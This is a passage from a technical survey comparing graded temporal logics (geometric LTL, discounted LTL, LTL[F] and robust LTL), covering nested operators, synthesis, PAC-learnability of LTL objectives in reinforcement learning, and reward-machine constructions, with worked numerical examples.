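With λ = 1 − μ, this is the expected value of the discounted "always" of de Alfaro and colleagues. The score changes continuously with ε, but it is fairly sensitive to ε when deadlines are long. Near ε = 0, a small increase in ε lowers the score by (1 − μ)/μ times that increase, which is 9 times for μ = 0.1 and 99 times for μ = 0.01.

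*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* gives a different formula, (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + pᵢ), for an agent that tries to stay in a good state. Here μ is the probability that the operator survives a step, although in the transition tables it is the probability of expiry. The paper also defines pᵢ as the probability of staying in the good state, which would give a more reliable action a lower score. The formula makes sense only if pᵢ is the probability of leaving that state. If μ is the probability of expiry and ε the probability of leaving, the formula becomes μ/(μ + ε), which omits the term for expiry and failure in the same step. The difference is small, since for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 this formula gives 0.909 and the tables give 0.917.

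Confusing the two meanings of μ is a more serious mistake. If p first holds at step 3, F_0.9 p scores 0.729 when 0.9 is the survival probability and 0.001 when it is the expiry probability. In the paper's operator definitions and tables, μ is the expiry probability, and *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* gives the notation the same meaning.

### Two requirements at once

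For single operators, then, geometric and discounted LTL agree. They part when a formula combines two of them. To evaluate φ ∧ ψ, geometric LTL runs both machines side by side, rejects as soon as one of them rejects, and accepts once both have accepted. The operators expire independently, so on a given trace the score of the whole is the product of the two scores. Discounted LTL takes the minimum. For F p ∧ F q with μ = 0.1, the results are:

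| p first holds at | q first holds at | Product (geometric LTL) | Minimum (discounted LTL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.254 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.206 | 0.349 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.167 | 0.387 |

Discounted LTL's minimum depends only on the longer of the two delays, so when q comes at step 10, the agent has no reason to reach p at step 3 instead of step 5. Geometric LTL's product depends on the sum of the delays, so reaching p earlier gives a higher value. The two logics can also rank traces in opposite orders. The last of the three traces is the best under the minimum and the worst under the product.

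The right ranking depends on the task. If p and q serve two different users, each user's wait matters, so the product is the better model. If one user needs both before starting work, only the later event matters, and the minimum is better.

The product can give long specifications very low scores. Ten requirements all met at step 3 score 0.729 under the minimum but about 0.04 under the product. Even repeating a requirement can lower the score. If each copy of F p in F p ∧ F p has its own deadline and p comes at step 3, the formula scores 0.729² ≈ 0.53. Someone who splits one requirement into several clauses may therefore change the task without meaning to.

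The rule for "or" also changes. Littman and colleagues define it through "not" and "and", so two scores x and y combine to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). If p comes at step 3 and q at step 10, F p ∨ F q scores about 0.82, compared with 0.729 if "or" took the maximum. The agent still gains by reaching q after p, as long as F p may already have expired.

### The grid worlds

Littman and colleagues illustrate the whole method with two grids of 25 coloured cells. The formula is

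(¬blue U_μ red) ∧ F_μ(red ∧ F_μ green),

so the agent must reach red without touching blue and then go on to green. It moves north, south, east or west, and with probability 0.02 it goes in one of the other three directions. In the first grid, the best policy goes to red and then to green. In the second, blue cells form a partial wall between them. The agent walks around the wall on its way to red and straight through it on its way to green, because "until" forbids blue only until the agent has reached red.

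Combining the formula with either grid gives an MDP with 98 states, about four times as many as the grid alone. Littman and colleagues point out that this behaviour is hard to get from an ordinary reward function, because both colours would need a positive reward and the agent might sensibly stop at either. The grids show that the construction works on a small scale, but the paper reports no success rates for them and no comparison with another method.

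Brown University's later *Understanding Language about Sequences of Actions* applied a probabilistic variant of LTL to robots that follow spoken-style commands in English. A neural network translates each command into a formula, which then serves as the goal in an MDP. The researchers tested the system in two simulated settings and on a physical robot. Commands whose formulas had a form absent from the training data remained a problem.

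### When one deadline contains another

Alur and colleagues object that geometric LTL has "unclear semantics for nesting operators". Nested operators are common in practice. Littman and colleagues want to express standard tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright, F G upright, and picking up a passenger before delivering them, F(picked_up ∧ F delivered).

The transition tables score such formulas, but the score is not always sensible. The outer operator runs a single copy of the inner machine and restarts it when necessary, while the outer deadline keeps running. Suppose both operators in F G upright have an expiry probability of 0.1 and the pendulum is always upright. The inner G succeeds only when it expires, and the outer F may expire first. At each position, the formula succeeds with probability 0.1 and continues with probability 0.9 × 0.9, when neither operator expires.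 This perfect trace therefore scores only V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 0.526.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, supply a precise definition, which they published shortly before Alur and colleagues raised the objection. They attach an expiry event e to each subformula that has a temporal operator with a deadline. At every position, e occurs with that operator's expiry probability, independently of all other positions and events. They then rewrite the formula in ordinary LTL:

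- F_μ φ becomes ¬e U φ: φ must come true before the operator expires.
- G_μ φ becomes φ U (φ ∧ e): φ must hold up to and including the position where the operator expires.
- φ U_μ ψ becomes (φ ∧ ¬e) U ψ: ψ must come true before expiry, and φ must hold until then.

The score of a trace is the probability, over all random expiry events, that it satisfies the rewritten formula. Without nesting, F and G keep the scores derived above. With nesting, the inner formula is now true or false at each position before the outer operator is applied. If the pendulum never falls, G upright is true at position 0, so the outer F is satisfied immediately and the formula scores 1.

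The following worked examples use an expiry probability of 0.1 for every operator and compare the two versions with discounted LTL at λ = 0.9:

| Formula and trace | 2017 tables | Expiry events | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G upright; always upright | 0.526 | 1 | 1 |
| F(picked_up ∧ F delivered); pickup at step 3 only, delivery at step 10 | 0.167 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| G(request → F grant); request at step 0, never a grant | 0.474 | 0 | 0 |

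In the taxi example, the tables discount the drive to the destination twice, because the outer deadline keeps running after the pickup. The last row is the most worrying, because the outer G may expire while the request is waiting, and the tables count this as success. An agent that ignores the only request thus scores almost 0.5. With expiry events, G requires the request at position 0 to be granted, so the agent scores 0.

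Geometric LTL still differs from discounted LTL under the new definition because it multiplies the scores of separate requirements. Suppose requests arrive at steps 0 and 20, and each is granted three steps later. Discounted LTL scores G(request → F grant) at 0.729, the value for the first request alone. With expiry events, the second request also counts if the outer G lasts long enough to reach it, so the score falls to about 0.705.

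Yang and colleagues therefore answer the objection, but their definition changes the scores of nested formulas, so anyone who implements geometric LTL has to decide which version to use. Yang and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for their version from finitely many samples.

### Deadlines the agent can see

In Littman and colleagues' product, the state records which operators have expired, so the policy can react to an expiry, whereas in Yang and colleagues' version the policy depends only on the history of the environment.

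Suppose a robot has to satisfy G_μ home ∧ F_μ away, with μ = 0.1 for both operators. It starts at home and may leave at any time. If it can't see the deadlines, the best it can do is choose a departure time in advance. If it is first away at step k, its score is (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 0.9ᵏ, which peaks at about 0.25 when k = 7. If it can see the deadlines, it stays until G expires and then leaves. This succeeds if G expires before F, with probability about 0.47.

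For a single F, G or U, seeing the deadline makes no difference, because the run is over once the operator expires. In larger formulas, an agent trained in the product must simulate the expiry events when deployed, and it may abandon a requirement because a simulated deadline has passed. In return, planning is easier, because the product remains a finite MDP even when each operator has its own expiry probability. That case is still open for discounted LTL.

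## How do quality operators rank different ways of satisfying a formula?

Discounted and geometric LTL both grade a trace by time. In the running example they give the prompt and minimal traces the same score, because both have a grant at the same position as the request and the formula doesn't mention a second step. In Boolean LTL a specifier can demand the second step by writing grant ∧ X grant, but then a one-step grant scores the same as no grant. *Formalizing and reasoning about quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2013) proposed LTL[F], in which a one-step grant can earn part of the full value. The F stands for a set of functions that the specifier chooses, not for "eventually".

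### Functions in place of connectives

In LTL[F], subformulas can be combined by any function that takes numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another. For a function f with k arguments,

V(f(φ₁, …, φₖ), i) = f(V(φ₁, i), …, V(φₖ, i)).

The other rules are the same as for the undiscounted operators in discounted LTL. "Not", "or" and "and" are the functions 1 − x, max and min, and x → y has the value max{1 − x, y}. If F contains only these functions, LTL[F] is Boolean LTL.

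Two further functions appear in most examples. Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with delay:

- **Scaling**, ∇_w φ, multiplies the value of φ by w, so the result can never exceed w.
- **Weighted average**, φ ⊕_w ψ, has the value w·V(φ) + (1 − w)·V(ψ).

Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, use the weighted average for a scheduler that should answer each request in the next cycle and keep the grant up for two cycles:

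G(request → X(grant ⊕_⅔ X grant)).

For a single request at step 0, the values are:

| Grant holds at | Value |
|---|---|
| steps 1 and 2 | ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 |
| step 1 only | ⅔ |
| step 2 only | ⅓ |
| steps 2 and 3 | ⅓ |
| step 3 or later only | 0 |

If there are several requests, the outer G takes the value of the worst-served one. The formula covers only two steps after each request, so a two-step grant that starts one step late earns no more than a one-step grant at that time. A specifier who wants to accept later grants can put "eventually" in front of the average, as Almagor and colleagues do in a similar formula. For the four traces of the running example, where a grant may come at the same step as the request, the two versions compare as follows:

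| Trace | G(request → (grant ⊕_⅔ X grant)) | G(request → F(grant ⊕_⅔ X grant)) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0 | 1 |
| Minimal | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Empty | 1 | 1 |

Both versions give the minimal trace and the prompt trace different scores. The first treats a late grant as a failure, and the second ignores the delay. Replacing F with F_0.9 would give the late trace a score of about 0.005 and leave the other three scores unchanged, but combining averaging with discounting makes model checking undecidable. The empty trace keeps its full score unless the specifier adds a clause that lowers the score of traces without requests.

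Scaling lowers the maximum value a subformula can contribute. Almagor and colleagues also define an operator that limits how much a subformula's failure can lower the score, giving it the value w·V(φ) + 1 − w. They apply it to a vending machine that must always have coffee or tea and should preferably have both. With w = ¾ on the preference, a machine that runs out of tea but not coffee scores ¼, and one that runs out of both at the same time scores 0. Having coins for change matters less, so that preference gets w = ⅛, and running out of coins lowers the score only to ⅞.

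### Why the number of values is finite

An LTL[F] formula φ can take at most 2^|φ| values, where |φ| is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, whereas a discounted formula can take infinitely many. The proof works upwards from the atomic propositions, which have two values each. X adds no new values, and U returns a value that one of its two subformulas has. A function returns at most one value for each combination of inputs, so its number of possible values is at most the product of those of its subformulas, which stays within 2^|φ| because the exponents add.

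The scheduler formula has 11 nodes when G is written using U, which gives a bound of 2,048 possible values, but it has only four (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1). Other formulas come much closer to the bound. In p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ …)) with equal weights, the first proposition contributes ½, the second ¼ and so on, like the digits of a binary number. With n propositions, the formula has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ different values.

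For any set of values, such as "at least ⅔", Almagor and colleagues construct a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces whose value is in the set. Each state contains a guess at the value of every subformula at the current position. The guesses must agree with the formula's functions, the propositions that hold now, and the guesses at the next position. For "eventually", these conditions alone would allow a run to guess at every step that a grant is coming later, even if none ever comes. The acceptance condition prevents this by requiring that, infinitely often, the guessed value of an "until" equals the current value of its right-hand side.

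This automaton has at most 2^(|φ|²) states, but it is nondeterministic, so its guesses can depend on events that haven't happened yet. A controller has to act before those events happen, so synthesis against random inputs uses a deterministic parity automaton, which has exactly one run on each trace. Each state has a whole-number rank, and the automaton accepts a trace if the highest rank that occurs infinitely often is even. For every set of values, there is such an automaton whose number of states is at most doubly exponential in |φ| and which has at most 2^|φ| ranks.

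A single threshold doesn't even need a new logic. Almagor and colleagues prove that for every LTL[F] formula and every set of values, some ordinary LTL formula is true on exactly the traces with a value in the set. For the scheduler:

- at least ⅓: G(request → X(grant ∨ X grant))
- at least ⅔: G(request → X grant)
- exactly 1: G(request → X(grant ∧ X grant))

An LTL[F] formula is therefore a compact way to write a ranked list of LTL formulas with a number attached to each. The list can be very long, and for some functions the equivalent LTL formula must be more than polynomially longer than the LTL[F] formula.

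### What it costs to check or build a system

To model-check a system, the algorithm picks a threshold, builds the automaton for values below it, and searches the system for a path the automaton accepts. Repeating this for each possible value finds a worst path and its exact score. Each repetition can reuse the same memory, so the problem stays in PSPACE, as for Boolean LTL. In discounted LTL, repeated tests only approximate the score.

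Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for Boolean LTL. The time it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and it is as hard as any problem solvable within that bound. This is the sense in which Almagor and colleagues say LTL[F] has "roughly the same complexity" as LTL. The claim assumes that the functions are no harder to compute than the rest of the problem, which is true of weighted averages. It also concerns only the worst case, and a formula with many values still needs many tests or a large automaton.

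### Three ways to judge a system

A controller produces different traces for different inputs, so a score for traces doesn't yet rank controllers. Almagor and Kupferman distinguish three scores:

- The **worst-case** score is the lowest value over all input sequences.
- The **almost-sure** score is the highest value that the controller reaches or exceeds with probability 1.
- The **expected** score is the mean value when the inputs follow a given probability distribution.

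Their example is a hard drive that has to close a connection after a write. Closing early frees the drive, but data may still arrive in the second cycle, and the controller must decide in the first cycle, before it knows. The formula is

(X data → ¬close) ∧ (¬X data → (close ∨ ∇_½ X close)).

If data arrives in the second cycle, closing in the first cycle loses the data and scores 0. If no data arrives, closing in the first cycle scores 1 and closing in the second scores ½. Let p be the probability that data arrives, with 0 < p < 1.

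| Controller | Data arrives | No data | Worst case | Almost sure | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Close a cycle later | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | (1 + p)/2 |

The expected scores are equal when 1 − p = (1 + p)/2, which gives p = ⅓. If p is greater than ⅓, waiting is better on all three scores. If p is less than ⅓, closing at once has the higher expected score, although it sometimes loses data. At p = 0.1, for example, the expected score is 0.9 for closing at once and 0.55 for waiting.

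The crossing point also depends on the weight the specifier gives to late closing. With a weight of 0.9 instead of ½, closing at once would have the higher expected score only for p below 1/11.

Worst-case and almost-sure scores are the same in this example, but they can differ widely. Suppose a scheduler should give two-step grants, and a second clause forbids two grants in a row if requests eventually stop forever. No scheduler can determine in advance whether requests will stop, so none can guarantee more than ⅔, and requests at two successive steps reduce the guarantee to ⅓. But if a request arrives independently with probability ½ at each step, requests stop forever with probability 0. A scheduler that always gives two-step grants then has an almost-sure score of 1 and a worst-case score of 0.

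Ranking strategies by their worst-case score can also leave ties where one strategy is clearly better. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, describe a game in which the environment moves first. After one of its moves, the agent scores 0 whatever it does, and after the other, the agent can choose to score 1 or 0. Every strategy has a worst-case score of 0, even one that chooses 0 when it could score 1. Camacho and colleagues therefore compare the score that a strategy can guarantee from each situation onwards, which favours choosing 1.

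Expected value breaks that tie too, provided the favourable move has positive probability, but maximizing it can mean accepting failures in exchange for a better average. In another example from Almagor and Kupferman, a controller must replace a battery at a charging station. Replacement at step t of k scores t/k, since replacing a battery early is wasteful, and passing every station without replacing it scores 0. If there are 100 steps, each with a 10% chance of a station, a controller that uses the first station it meets has an expected score of about 0.10. One that uses the first station from step 50 onwards scores about 0.58, and one that waits until step 80 scores about 0.77 but fails to replace the battery in about 11% of runs. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a dead battery does, but the formula scores a failure only 0.01 below a replacement at the first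 step. Almagor and Kupferman therefore also solve a version of the problem with a guaranteed minimum score.

### Finding the best expected score

To maximise the expected score, Almagor and Kupferman turn the formula into an MDP, which they call the achievability MDP. The construction relies on the finite set of values v₁, …, vₙ:

1. For each value vᵢ, build a deterministic parity automaton that accepts exactly the traces with that value.
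2. Run all these automata side by side. A state of the MDP records the current state of each one.
3. Let the controller choose the outputs as its actions, and draw the inputs at random.
4. Find the end components. These are sets of states in which the controller can stay forever, whatever inputs arrive, and still get from any state to any other.
5. Give each state in an end component a reward equal to the highest value that the controller can secure from there with probability 1. All other states get 0.
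6. Choose the policy with the highest expected average reward per step over an infinite run.

Using the long-run average makes the rewards match the formula. Every run eventually enters an end component and never leaves it, and all states in a component have the same reward. The finitely many steps before the run enters the component don't affect the average, so the run's average reward is exactly the component's value.

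In the hard-drive example, two cycles determine the value. If the controller closes at once, the run moves with probability p to a part of the MDP with reward 0 and otherwise to a part with reward 1, so the average reward is 1 − p. If it closes later, the reward is 1 with probability p and ½ otherwise, so the average is (1 + p)/2.

Standard methods find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. From this policy, Almagor and Kupferman build a finite-state controller whose expected score is the highest any controller can attain, even with unlimited memory. The MDP can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which puts the problem in 2EXPTIME. Boolean synthesis is already 2EXPTIME-hard, so the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

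The main construction assumes that each input signal is true half the time. The method also works when another MDP generates the inputs, which lets them depend on the controller's earlier actions. The running time is polynomial in the size of that MDP. An engineer who has a model of the environment can therefore compute an optimal policy for any LTL[F] formula small enough to handle.

### Grading without weights

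All these scores depend on numbers that someone chose. In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) wanted a graded logic that needs only the LTL formula. They were motivated by a weakness in specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". In Boolean LTL, if the environment violates its assumption even once, the implication is true whatever the system does.

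Robust LTL has five truth values. Each is a string of four bits, and the order runs from 0000 to 1111. Only 1111 means true, and the other four are degrees of falsehood. For G p, the bits are the Boolean values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p. The same construction gives four conditions for the request formula:

| Value | G p | G(request → F grant) |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds | every request gets a grant |
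| 0111 | p fails only finitely often | if requests keep coming, so do grants |
| 0011 | p holds and fails infinitely often | if requests eventually come at every step, grants keep coming |
| 0001 | p holds only finitely often | if requests come at every step, there is at least one grant |
| 0000 | p never holds | requests come at every step and there is never a grant |

In the last column, a trace gets the highest value whose condition it meets. The conditions for 0111 and 0011 are known in verification as strong and weak fairness. Tabuada and Neider take the appearance of these two conditions as a sign that the semantics is natural.

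The value of a conjunction is the smaller of its two sides' values. An implication is fully true if its right side has at least the value of its left side, and otherwise it has the value of the right side. Suppose the specification is G p → G q, where p is an assumption about the environment and q is a requirement on the system. If the environment violates p, but only finitely often, then G p has the value 0111, and the implication is fully true only if q also fails at most finitely often.

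The computational complexity again resembles that of LTL. For a formula with k subformulas, the automaton has about 5ᵏ states instead of 2ᵏ. Anyone can reinterpret an existing LTL specification in robust LTL without changing it.

Robust LTL grades only violations, so the prompt, late, minimal and empty traces all score 1111 because they all satisfy the request formula. Tabuada and Neider sketch a dual logic that grades satisfaction instead, with 0000 as the only false value. In this logic, F p is better satisfied if p holds infinitely often than if it holds once. But the value depends on how often p holds, not when, so a single p at step 0 scores the same as a single p at step 50.

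The built-in order may also be wrong for a given task. A trace with one request and no grant gets 0111, the mildest violation, because requests don't keep coming. A trace with a thousand requests, of which only the last is never granted, gets the same value. A user who made the only request in the first trace would probably rank that trace at the bottom.

### Choosing the weights

Tabuada and Neider object that LTL[F] makes the designer assign every atomic proposition a value between 0 and 1. But in the 2016 definition by Almagor and colleagues, atomic propositions are true or false, and the designer has to supply only the functions and their weights. Graded propositions are an extension. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) uses them in a logic about the strategies of several agents, for example for the height at which a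 drone flies.

A second objection is that "and" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and that the 2013 paper uses the minimum without discussing whether it is the best choice. If two requirements each have value ⅔, their conjunction has value ⅔ under the minimum, 4/9 under the product and ⅓ under a third common rule, max{0, a + b − 1}. Someone writing a specification can add any of these rules to LTL[F] as a function. The objection is stronger for the temporal operators, because "always" takes a minimum over time in every version of the logic.

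Explicit weights are useful because others can read and question them. An engineer who sees the ⅔ in the scheduler formula knows that the first cycle of a grant counts twice as much as the second. Almagor and colleagues show how to compute the largest difference between the values of two formulas over all traces. For example, changing the scheduler's weight from ⅔ to ¾ never changes a trace's value by more than 1/12.

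Numbers are also necessary for comparing risks. Suppose one policy always achieves 0011, while another achieves 1111 with probability ½ and 0000 otherwise. The order of the five truth values doesn't determine which is better. LTL[F] can express the same five levels as an average of G p, F G p, G F p and F p, and with equal weights both policies have an expected score of ½. Unequal weights can give either policy the higher score, so the specifier has to decide which to prefer.

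The logic gives no guidance on choosing the weight. Almagor and Kupferman use ⅔ in their formula for the two-step grant, while Almagor and colleagues use ¾ in nearly the same formula. Both weights are only illustrations, and both give the same ranking of the possible services for a single request. However, they can lead to different rankings of schedulers. Suppose one scheduler always gives a prompt one-step grant, and another gives a full two-step grant 60% of the time and a late one-step grant otherwise. With a weight of ⅔, their expected scores are 0.67 and 0.73, so the second scheduler ranks higher. With a weight of ¾, the scores are 0.75 and 0.70, so the first ranks higher.

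Sometimes a measurement determines the weights. In one example from Almagor and colleagues, two servers share a task and the first sends twice as many messages, so its quality gets a weight of ⅔. When no such quantity exists, a method in their 2013 work can generate the weights automatically from sample traces, although a person still has to give each trace a satisfaction value.

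## Can an agent learn to maximise a discounted LTL score?

A reinforcement learning agent usually knows which states and actions exist but not the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate them by trying actions and observing the results. For most Boolean LTL formulas, no number of trials fixed in advance guarantees a nearly optimal policy, but such a number exists if every temporal operator has a discount factor below 1.

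### Two actions that look equally safe

Alur and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a safe state that can choose between two actions. One always leaves the agent where it is. The other usually does the same, but with a small probability δ leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. The agent doesn't know which action is risky, and its task is G safe.

An agent satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it always takes the harmless action, and with probability 0 if it always takes the risky one, because a constant chance of failure at each step leads to failure eventually. Mixing the two doesn't help. Any infinite sequence of choices contains at least one of the actions infinitely often, and if that action is the risky one, the agent fails with probability 1. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two possible environments therefore add up to at most 1. For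 example, if the probability is 0.9 when the left action is risky, it is at most 0.1 when the right one is.

The agent can tell the environments apart only by seeing a failure. If δ is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tries of the risky action produce none. If δ is one in a million, the chance is 99.9%. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* derives a lower bound for similar pairs of environments, and the same calculation works here. An agent that may end up with a bad policy with probability at most α needs at least

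log(2α) / log(1 − δ)

samples. The factor of 2 appears because an agent that has seen no failure can still guess correctly half the time. For α = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples if δ is 0.1, 1,609 if δ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if δ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know δ, so it never knows whether it has tried often enough.

### Probably approximately correct

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure probability α. A PAC algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − α, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, α, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

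*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas such as G safe. In its slightly different version of the definition, the algorithm proposes a policy after every step, and only a limited number of these proposals may miss the tolerance. Suppose an algorithm could guarantee, with probability 0.9, at most 1,000 bad proposals. If δ is 0.00005, then with probability above 0.9 no failure occurs during the first 2,001 steps, in which case the agent sees exactly the same thing in both environments. For the guarantee to hold in each environment, most of the 2,001 proposals made in these steps would have to be good for that environment with probability at least 0.8. No policy is good in both environments, so these two events exclude each other, and their probabilities cannot add up to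 1.6.

The result also applies beyond safety. According to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, the only LTL formulas with a PAC algorithm are those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "A grant within 10 steps" is one of them, while F goal and G(request → F grant) are not. For every other formula, the proof finds a loop that a trace can repeat any number of times before leaving, and the formula is satisfied in one case and violated in the other, depending on whether the trace stays forever or leaves. For G safe, the loop is remaining in the safe state. An environment that leaves the loop with a tiny probability then recreates the problem of the two actions.

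Existing algorithms showed this dependence in the paper's experiments. In one task, one action led to the goal with probability p per step and the other led to a dead end with the same probability. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples to come within 0.1 of the optimum in 90% of runs.

### How a discount limits the damage

If the task is instead G_λ safe, a small failure probability δ lowers the expected score only slightly, as with the machine that may break down. With λ = 0.99 and δ at one in ten thousand, always taking the risky action still has an expected score of about 0.99. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore ignore any failure probability up to one in ten thousand. If the probability is larger, 50,000 tries of the risky action would show at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

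The guarantee requires a discount on every operator, which excludes the natural graded version of the running example, G(request → F_0.9 grant). Suppose the bad state produces a request at every step and never a grant. A trace then scores 1 if the agent never enters the bad state and 0 if it does, exactly as for G safe, so the impossibility proof applies unchanged. To make the formula learnable, the specifier has to discount the outer "always" as well. The score then becomes insensitive to late failures, which makes learning possible but also changes the task the formula specifies.

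### Cutting off the trace

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm if all its discount factors are below 1, even if they differ. Let λ be the largest factor in the formula. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a horizon T of at least log ε / log λ. If two traces agree up to position T, their satisfaction values then differ by at most ε, because each step of delay multiplies the influence of later events by at most λ. For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, T is 459 steps, the same as the event horizon for a threshold of 0.01.
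2. Unroll the MDP for T steps, so that each state also records the labels of all earlier positions. The policy may need this history to know which parts of the formula are still open.
3. Give no reward until the end, and then pay the formula's value on the recorded trace, counting everything beyond it as 0.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length on the unrolled MDP.

The cut-off can change the scores of the learned and optimal policies by up to ε each, and the learned policy may itself fall short by another ε, so the total loss is at most 3ε. The published proof sketch gives 2ε, but the constant doesn't affect the theorem because one can start with a smaller ε. Under the 3ε bound, an agent with λ = 0.99 would need a horizon of 568 steps to get within 0.01 of the optimum.

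This proves that a finite number of samples is enough, but the method is not practical. With a single atomic proposition, there are 2⁴⁵⁹ (more than 10¹³⁸) possible label histories of length 459. The definition of PAC used here requires only that the number of samples be finite.

### From a computable score to a learnable one

Yang and colleagues show that the same argument works for a much larger class of objectives, those whose score a program can compute to any requested precision by reading the trace from the beginning. The program must stop to return an answer, so it reads only finitely many positions. They use a classical theorem to show that for each precision a single horizon is enough for all traces. The learner can find this horizon by running the program on all prefixes of length 1, then 2, then 3, until it reaches a length at which the program never tries to read past the end of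 a prefix. The proof then continues as before, giving a single reward at the horizon and using an algorithm for fixed-length tasks.

Most Boolean LTL formulas fail the condition. After a program has read any number of safe steps, G safe could still turn out to be true or false, so those steps don't determine the score even to within 0.4.

Geometric LTL meets it, with the random expiry events that Yang and colleagues use to define nested formulas. If all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, nothing after that step can affect the result. The chance that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − μ₁μ₂…)ᴴ, where the μ's are the expiry probabilities, so a horizon of

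H = log ε / log(1 − μ₁μ₂…)

is long enough. For one operator with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this gives 459 steps, the same as for discounted LTL. For two such operators it gives about 46,000. The bound can be far too cautious, because it waits for a coincidence that the formula may not need. For F p ∧ F q, for example, 459 steps are still enough, since the score is a product of two powers of 0.99.

A score can also be learnable without being computable in this sense. Yang and colleagues construct one that gives 0 to one irregular trace and 1 to all others. In a finite environment, any policy without memory avoids that trace with probability 1, so every such policy is already optimal. They know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for a similar reason, and conjecture that their condition covers most or all of the learnable ones.

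### When the agent has to count without limit

A near-optimal policy for discounted LTL needs only finite memory, but an exactly optimal one may need infinite memory. This never happens in Boolean LTL, where some finite-memory policy is always optimal. Alur and colleagues prove it with an MDP of three states, which one can picture as a robot's working day. The robot first waits for a charger to become free, for a random number of steps n that it cannot influence. It then charges for m steps, where m is its own choice, and finally drives to the depot and stays there. The formula is

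F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charging ∧ F_λ₂ depot, with λ₁ < λ₂.

The left side rewards a long charge that starts early, and the right side rewards reaching the depot soon. "And" takes the minimum, so the value is

min{λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), λ₂ⁿ⁺ᵐ}.

Charging longer raises the left term and lowers the right one. The best m is therefore within a step of the point where they are equal, which is where λ₂ᵐ(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)ⁿ) = 1. For λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, this gives:

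| Wait for the charger (n) | Balancing charge time | Best whole number (m) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 23 | 0.011 |

While the robot waits, the left term shrinks by 20% per step and the right term by only 10%, so the longer it waits, the longer it has to charge to balance the two terms. For long waits, each extra step of waiting adds about 1.1 steps of charging. To choose the best m, the robot must remember n exactly, and n has no upper limit. Every wait length has a positive probability, so choosing a suboptimal m for even one value of n lowers the expected value.

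However, a robot that stops counting at 20 steps loses at most about 0.01, because even the best choice after a wait that long is worth only about that much.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the two terms shrink equally during the wait, and the balancing charge time is 6.6 steps for every n. With a single discount factor, an agent still needs some memory, and more as λ approaches 1. For G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, where the agent decides how long to keep p true, the two terms balance after 6.6 steps if λ = 0.9 and after 69 if λ = 0.99. But the memory needed is always finite, which allows a much smaller construction than the unrolled MDP.

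### A reward machine for one discount factor

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads a trace and emits a reward at each step. For any formula whose temporal operators all have the same discount factor λ, Alur and colleagues build a reward machine whose discounted rewards add up exactly to the satisfaction value:

r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + … = V(φ, 0).

Every reward lies between 0 and 1 − λ. A machine that pays 1 − λ forever has a total of 1, so it represents "true", and one that always pays 0 represents "false". The construction starts with the atomic propositions and works outwards:

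- **p**: read the first position. If p holds there, pay 1 − λ at this and every later step, and otherwise pay 0 throughout.
- **¬φ**: take the machine for φ and replace each reward r with (1 − λ) − r. The total changes from V to 1 − V.
- **X_λ φ**: pay 0 for one step, then start the machine for φ. The delay multiplies its total by λ.

"Or" is harder, because its value is the larger of two totals and the machine must start paying before it knows which one that is. It runs the machines for both sides in parallel and stores the difference between their running totals. After n steps, the stored difference is

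ζ = (total of the left side − total of the right side) / λⁿ.

Dividing the lead by λⁿ puts it on the same scale as rewards at the current step. If the two sides' rewards at this step are r₁ and r₂, the new difference is (ζ + r₁ − r₂)/λ.

The combined machine outputs rewards that keep its running total equal to the larger of the two sides' totals. Normally it gives the reward of the side that is ahead. When the other side overtakes, the machine gives that side's reward minus the amount by which it was behind. Once ζ reaches 1 or −1, the side that is behind can no longer overtake, since its future rewards are worth at most 1 in total in current terms. The machine then drops that side and continues with the other.

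The following example uses the formula ¬X_λ p ∨ X_λ q with λ = ⅔, on a trace where p and q both hold at position 1. The left side is worth 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ and the right side ⅔, so the rewards should add up to the larger value, ⅔.

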